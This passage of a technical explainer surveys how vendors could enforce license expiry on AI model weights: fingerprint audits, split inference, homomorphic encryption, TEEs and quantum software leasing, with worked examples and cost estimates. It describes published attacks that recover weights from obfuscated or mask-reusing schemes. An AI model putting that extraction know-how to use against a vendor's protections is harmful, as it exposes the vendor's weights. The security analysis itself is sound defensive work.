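OML 1.0, the version they built, detects some violations afterward rather than locking the model. The owner adds *fingerprints*, which are secret questions that work like the watermark triggers described earlier. A company that wants to offer the model as a service signs a license, puts down a deposit and agrees to report every use. Inspectors pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the service gives the expected response but the company has no record of authorization for that query, the company loses its deposit.

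If the company fails to report a fraction α of its queries, its chance of escaping detection in n independent checks is (1 − α)ⁿ. A company that hides 10% of its queries would escape detection in 50 checks about 0.5% of the time. In tests on a model of about 7 billion parameters, the researchers could add around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy.

Fine-tuning can erase some of the fingerprints. When a model had no more than 2,000, at least half typically survived ordinary fine-tuning. If exactly half survived and the inspectors didn't know which, the same company's chance of escaping 50 checks would rise to about 8%. A company that deliberately tried to remove or filter out the fingerprints might have a higher chance of escaping.

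In slides for a 2025 workshop, Cheng and colleagues describe OML 1.0 as "without Loyalty", meaning it doesn't check permission before the model answers. They acknowledge that the inspections won't detect private use, and that the owner can't withdraw access once a company has the model.

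## Keeping something the user cannot copy

Most of the locks described so far eventually give the customer's machine everything it needs to run the model, and the customer can copy whatever the machine holds. To enforce an end date, a vendor has to withhold something the model needs for every answer, or supply it in a form the customer can't copy. The vendor could keep part of the model on its own server, keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs, hide them inside a chip the customer can't read, or encode the program in a quantum state.

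### Part of the model on the vendor's server

Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, divide a language model between the user's machine and a trusted server. A layer's weights form a *matrix*, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix W as a sum of simpler patterns, from the most influential to the least:

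W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u and v are lists of numbers that define a pattern, and σ is its strength. In the layers that SLIP splits, the server keeps the k strongest patterns, Wₛ, and the user gets the rest, Wᵤ. Wₛ never leaves the server. AdaLoc also withholds the most important weights, but it sends them to the user at the first unlock.

Suppose a layer has a matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The server keeps the matrix's strongest pattern, which has two identical rows, (4.5, 4.5), and the user gets the remainder, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). For the input (2, 1), the full layer gives (14, 13), but the user's part gives only (0.5, −0.5). The server's part supplies the missing (13.5, 13.5). A real vendor has to withhold more than one pattern, because the patterns are perpendicular to one another and someone who has all but one can work out the direction of the last.

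The two machines can't simply exchange their results. A user who saw the input and output of a split layer often enough could solve a set of equations for the missing weights. The server therefore disguises the layer's input, a, with a random list of numbers, r:

1. Before the query, the server picks r and calculates c = Wᵤr.
2. It sends a + r to the user's machine.
3. The user's machine multiplies this by its part of the matrix and returns Wᵤ(a + r).
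4. The server subtracts c, which leaves Wᵤa. It adds its own part, Wₛa, and completes the layer.

In the example, let r be (7, 3). The user's machine receives (9, 4) and returns (2.5, −2.5). The server subtracts c, which is (2, −2), and gets the correct result, (0.5, −0.5). In the real scheme, the numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, like the hours on a clock. Every possible value of a + r is therefore equally likely, and the user learns nothing about a.

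For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and k = 50, the server's part takes about 410,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the user's. But calculating c for a new mask also takes 16.8 million, so the server saves no work if it uses a new mask every time, although it can calculate c in advance.

In their overhead estimate, Refael and colleagues instead have the server build each mask from 50 random lists. This takes much less work, but reusing the same lists is risky. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) show in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that masks drawn from a small, fixed stock can expose the weights, though they tested a related system called TransLinkGuard, not SLIP.

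Refael and colleagues also calculated the delay rather than measuring it. They treated Llama 2 as 224 simple layers, split 70 of them, and assumed a connection with a 35-millisecond delay. They estimated a total of 222 milliseconds, with the server doing about 1.5% of the calculation. However, their formula counts the 35 milliseconds only once, and the machines must exchange messages at every split layer. Seventy such delays add up to about 2.5 seconds per token, or 5 seconds if the 35 milliseconds covers only one direction. A 400-token answer would then take at least 16 minutes. A server in the customer's building would respond faster, but the vendor would have to protect it from the customer.

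In tests on three language models, removing fewer than ten patterns from the most sensitive layers ruined the models' ability to predict text. An attacker might also try to repair the user's part by training it. To test this, Refael and colleagues fine-tuned damaged versions of Phi-2, a small language model, on a public dataset. The damage persisted when the user had 92% to 97.5% of the weights, but the model became easier to repair when the user had more. They tried only one model and a light form of fine-tuning, so a determined attacker might do better.

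*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves that the exchange of messages reveals nothing more about the server's part, even if the user cheats by returning wrong results. The server can detect cheating by comparing a random combination of the returned numbers with a value it has prepared. If the numbers wrap around at about 2³¹ and the server makes one such check per layer, the chance of missing a wrong result across 70 layers is at most 1 in 30 million. The proof assumes that the split is "safe", meaning that the user's part gives an attacker no real advantage over someone who can only query the model. Refael and colleagues present the split's safety as a hypothesis supported by their experiments.

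If the split is safe, revocation works almost immediately, because the model can't produce another token once the server stops replying. Changing the clock, reusing saved licenses or modifying the client doesn't help the user. But a server failure stops every honest customer just as quickly, and nobody can use the model offline. In SLIP the server also receives the user's input, so a hospital would have to share its patient data with whoever runs the server.

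### Computing on encrypted weights

With homomorphic encryption, the user's machine could do the whole calculation without decrypting the weights. For example, a toy cipher might multiply every weight by a secret number such as 37, turning the weights 5 and 4 into 185 and 148. For the input (2, 1), the user calculates 2 × 185 + 1 × 148 = 518, and the vendor divides by 37 to get the correct answer, 14.

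The user can't do the division, because anyone who knows the number 37 can also decrypt the weights. Real schemes hide the weights far better, but if they use a single key, the key that decrypts the result also decrypts the weights. The vendor therefore has to decrypt the result of every query, and it can end access by refusing. It also needs a way to check that the user has submitted a genuine answer and not a piece of the encrypted weights.

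The encryption schemes that researchers use for language models can only add, multiply and rearrange encrypted numbers, so researchers approximate the model's other operations. An encrypted number allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the machine has to refresh it. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one refresh took 18.8 milliseconds on an H100 GPU, and a language model needs many of them.

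Current systems protect the user's input from a company that runs the model, and the company's weights remain readable. Three projects from 2026 report times for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Project | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Process a 128-token input | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | Process a 128-token input | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Process a 128-token input | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
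| Yu and colleagues | Generate one token | GPU | Under 100 s |

The first row comes from *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which explicitly leaves the weights unprotected. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds on the same task and hardware, so progress has been fast.

The last row, from *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), matters most for a chatbot. At 100 seconds per token, a 400-token answer takes about 11 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the 70-billion-parameter model would need 97 hours for the same answer, which is longer than a 72-hour license lasts.

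Encrypting the weights as well would make this slower. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computation than other encrypted operations. If the user's input stays readable, the first layer can avoid such multiplications, but its output is encrypted, so every later layer has to multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted weights.

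### Hardware that its owner cannot read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) holds the key and the plaintext weights on the user's machine. The vendor's server releases the key only after verifying, by attestation, that the TEE is running approved software. The user can't alter that software without changing the attestation, so the software can enforce the expiry date even offline, provided it has a trustworthy clock and protected records. Of the four approaches, this is the only one available today that can combine offline use with an enforced end date.

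Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends treating the release of weights and keys as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence from the machine no longer matches the approved state. The Weight Custody Manifest has a similar rule. As Microsoft acknowledges, a disconnected machine can't receive a live revocation, so the delay of up to 72 hours in the running example remains.

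Microsoft warns that the protection also has to cover the path to the GPU. A vendor can avoid the GPU by running the whole model in the processor's protected area, but this is slow. In tests of two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, *SpliTEE* (2026) found that sharing the work with an ordinary GPU was nearly twice as fast. *SpliTEE* protects the user's input, but a vendor who shares the work this way also has to hide the weights from the GPU.

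Several designs try to do this by disguising the weights before they leave the TEE. The GPU multiplies the input X by the disguised weights, and the TEE corrects the result. The obvious disguise is to add a random number to every weight. If R is the matrix of random numbers, the GPU calculates X(W + R) and the TEE subtracts XR. But *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so the TEE saves no work by using the GPU.

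Designers therefore use disguises that take less computation, such as shuffling the columns of the matrix, rescaling them or changing only a few entries. Zhou and colleagues found that in several of these schemes, the disguised weights still reveal much of the original structure. They built close imitations of the protected models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Their attack relies on the vendor having adapted a public model, which gives the attacker a starting point. They also propose a stronger disguise, but tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim it is secure in general. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports a separate break of ArrowCloak, one of the same schemes.

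Protected GPUs make such disguises unnecessary, because the weights can stay inside protected hardware throughout. The vendor then has to trust the chip makers and the approved software, and consider what the customer can physically do to the machine. Researchers demonstrated physical attacks on such hardware in 2025. Microsoft calls for physical controls to cover what attestation can't detect. If the machine is in the customer's building, the vendor has to either rely on the customer to maintain those controls or send someone to inspect them.

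Device-bound licenses, such as those in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, also restrict the customer to one machine. The paper says that licensing weights to particular hardware appears to be new, although encrypted video already relies on keys held in a device's TEE. Its first author has patent applications pending on several parts of the wider design and wants standards bodies such as IEEE to adopt it.

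Device binding works well against casual sharing, but it doesn't by itself make a license expire. One advantage the proposal lists is that a vendor outage doesn't affect a model running locally, but the same independence from the vendor would let a revoked device keep running the model.

### A program the user has to give back

The copying argument applies to ordinary bits but not to quantum states, because no procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. In principle, a vendor could therefore supply a program as a quantum state that the customer can use but not duplicate.

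Ananth and La Placa (2020), in *Secure Software Leasing*, define such a scheme with four procedures:

1. *Gen* creates a secret key for the vendor.
2. *Lessor* uses that key to turn an ordinary program C into a quantum state, ρ.
3. *Run* lets the customer use ρ to calculate C(x) for any input x.
4. *Check* lets the vendor use the secret key to test whether a returned state is genuine.

For a lease with an end date, the scheme is secure if a customer can't return a state that passes *Check* and keep another that computes C with *Run*. For a lease with no end date, it is secure if a customer can't turn one leased state into two that both work with *Run*. These guarantees apply to customers with realistic computing power, even if they have a quantum computer.

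Ordinary software can't satisfy either definition, because the customer can save an identical copy before returning the program.

Even a perfect quantum lease wouldn't stop working by itself on the end date, because a customer who refuses to return the quantum state can keep using it. The vendor would at least know that the state was missing and could enforce the contract, whereas a customer who returns an ordinary program may have kept a secret copy. That isn't enough for a vendor trying to recall a dangerous model, because the customer most likely to misuse the model is also likely to refuse to return it.

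Secure leasing is also weaker than *quantum copy protection*, an earlier idea by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Copy protection prevents a second working version of any kind, while secure leasing prevents only one that works with the official *Run* procedure. Ananth and La Placa give the example of Microsoft Office, where pirated copies that couldn't run on Windows would do Microsoft little harm. The distinction matters more for an AI model, since a pirate would be willing to use a different inference program.

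Neither kind of protection works for a function that someone can learn by querying it, because that person can build a new version from the answers. Ananth and La Placa prove that quantum states also can't protect some functions that aren't learnable in this way, assuming that certain quantum-resistant encryption methods are secure. They construct a family of such functions for which anyone with a working quantum version can efficiently convert it into an ordinary program and copy that freely. Like the impossibility theorem for obfuscation, this result rules out a method that works for every program, but not methods that protect particular kinds of program.

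The construction works for one kind of program, called *compute-and-compare*, which performs a calculation on its input and outputs 1 if the result equals a secret value, and 0 otherwise. The simplest example is a password checker. Another checks whether certain positions in the input match a secret pattern and ignores the rest. Someone who can only query such a program will practically never find an input that produces a 1, although its creator must be able to find one from the program's description. The construction also needs a trusted party to set it up and relies on advanced cryptographic tools, including a special form of obfuscation.

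The construction doesn't cover functions like neural networks. A checker for a 128-bit password outputs 0 for all but one of about 3 × 10³⁸ inputs, so an attacker learns almost nothing from a typical answer, but an attacker can learn from nearly every answer a useful language model gives. A method that covered language models would also need a quantum computer that could store and run a model with billions of weights, and existing machines are far too small.

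### Four ways to enforce an end date

| Approach | Offline use | Time to revoke | Main cost | What the vendor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the model on a server | None | One token | Seconds of delay per token over the internet | Its own server, and that the user's part is of little value |
| Encrypted weights | The machine can calculate offline, but the user can't read the result | One answer at most | More than a minute per token, even for a small model | The encryption, and its own protection of the key |
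| TEE | Until the license expires | Up to 72 hours in the running example | Special hardware, including a protected GPU for good speed | Chip makers, approved software, the clock and physical security |
| Quantum lease | Yes, in principle | When the customer returns the state | A large quantum computer and a method that doesn't yet exist for neural networks | Cryptographic assumptions, a trusted setup and the customer's willingness to return the state |

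A vendor can combine the first and third approaches by keeping the strongest patterns in a TEE on the user's machine instead of on a remote server. Refael and colleagues suggest this to reduce the delay. It would also restore offline use, but revocation would again depend on the expiry date and the hardware.

None of the four prevents a customer from training a substitute on the model's answers. Refael and colleagues know of no rigorous defense against this, only improvised ones such as limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the answers. A server that takes part in every query can reliably count queries and cut off a customer who exceeds the limit. A TEE can enforce a limit offline if it has a counter that the customer can't reset.
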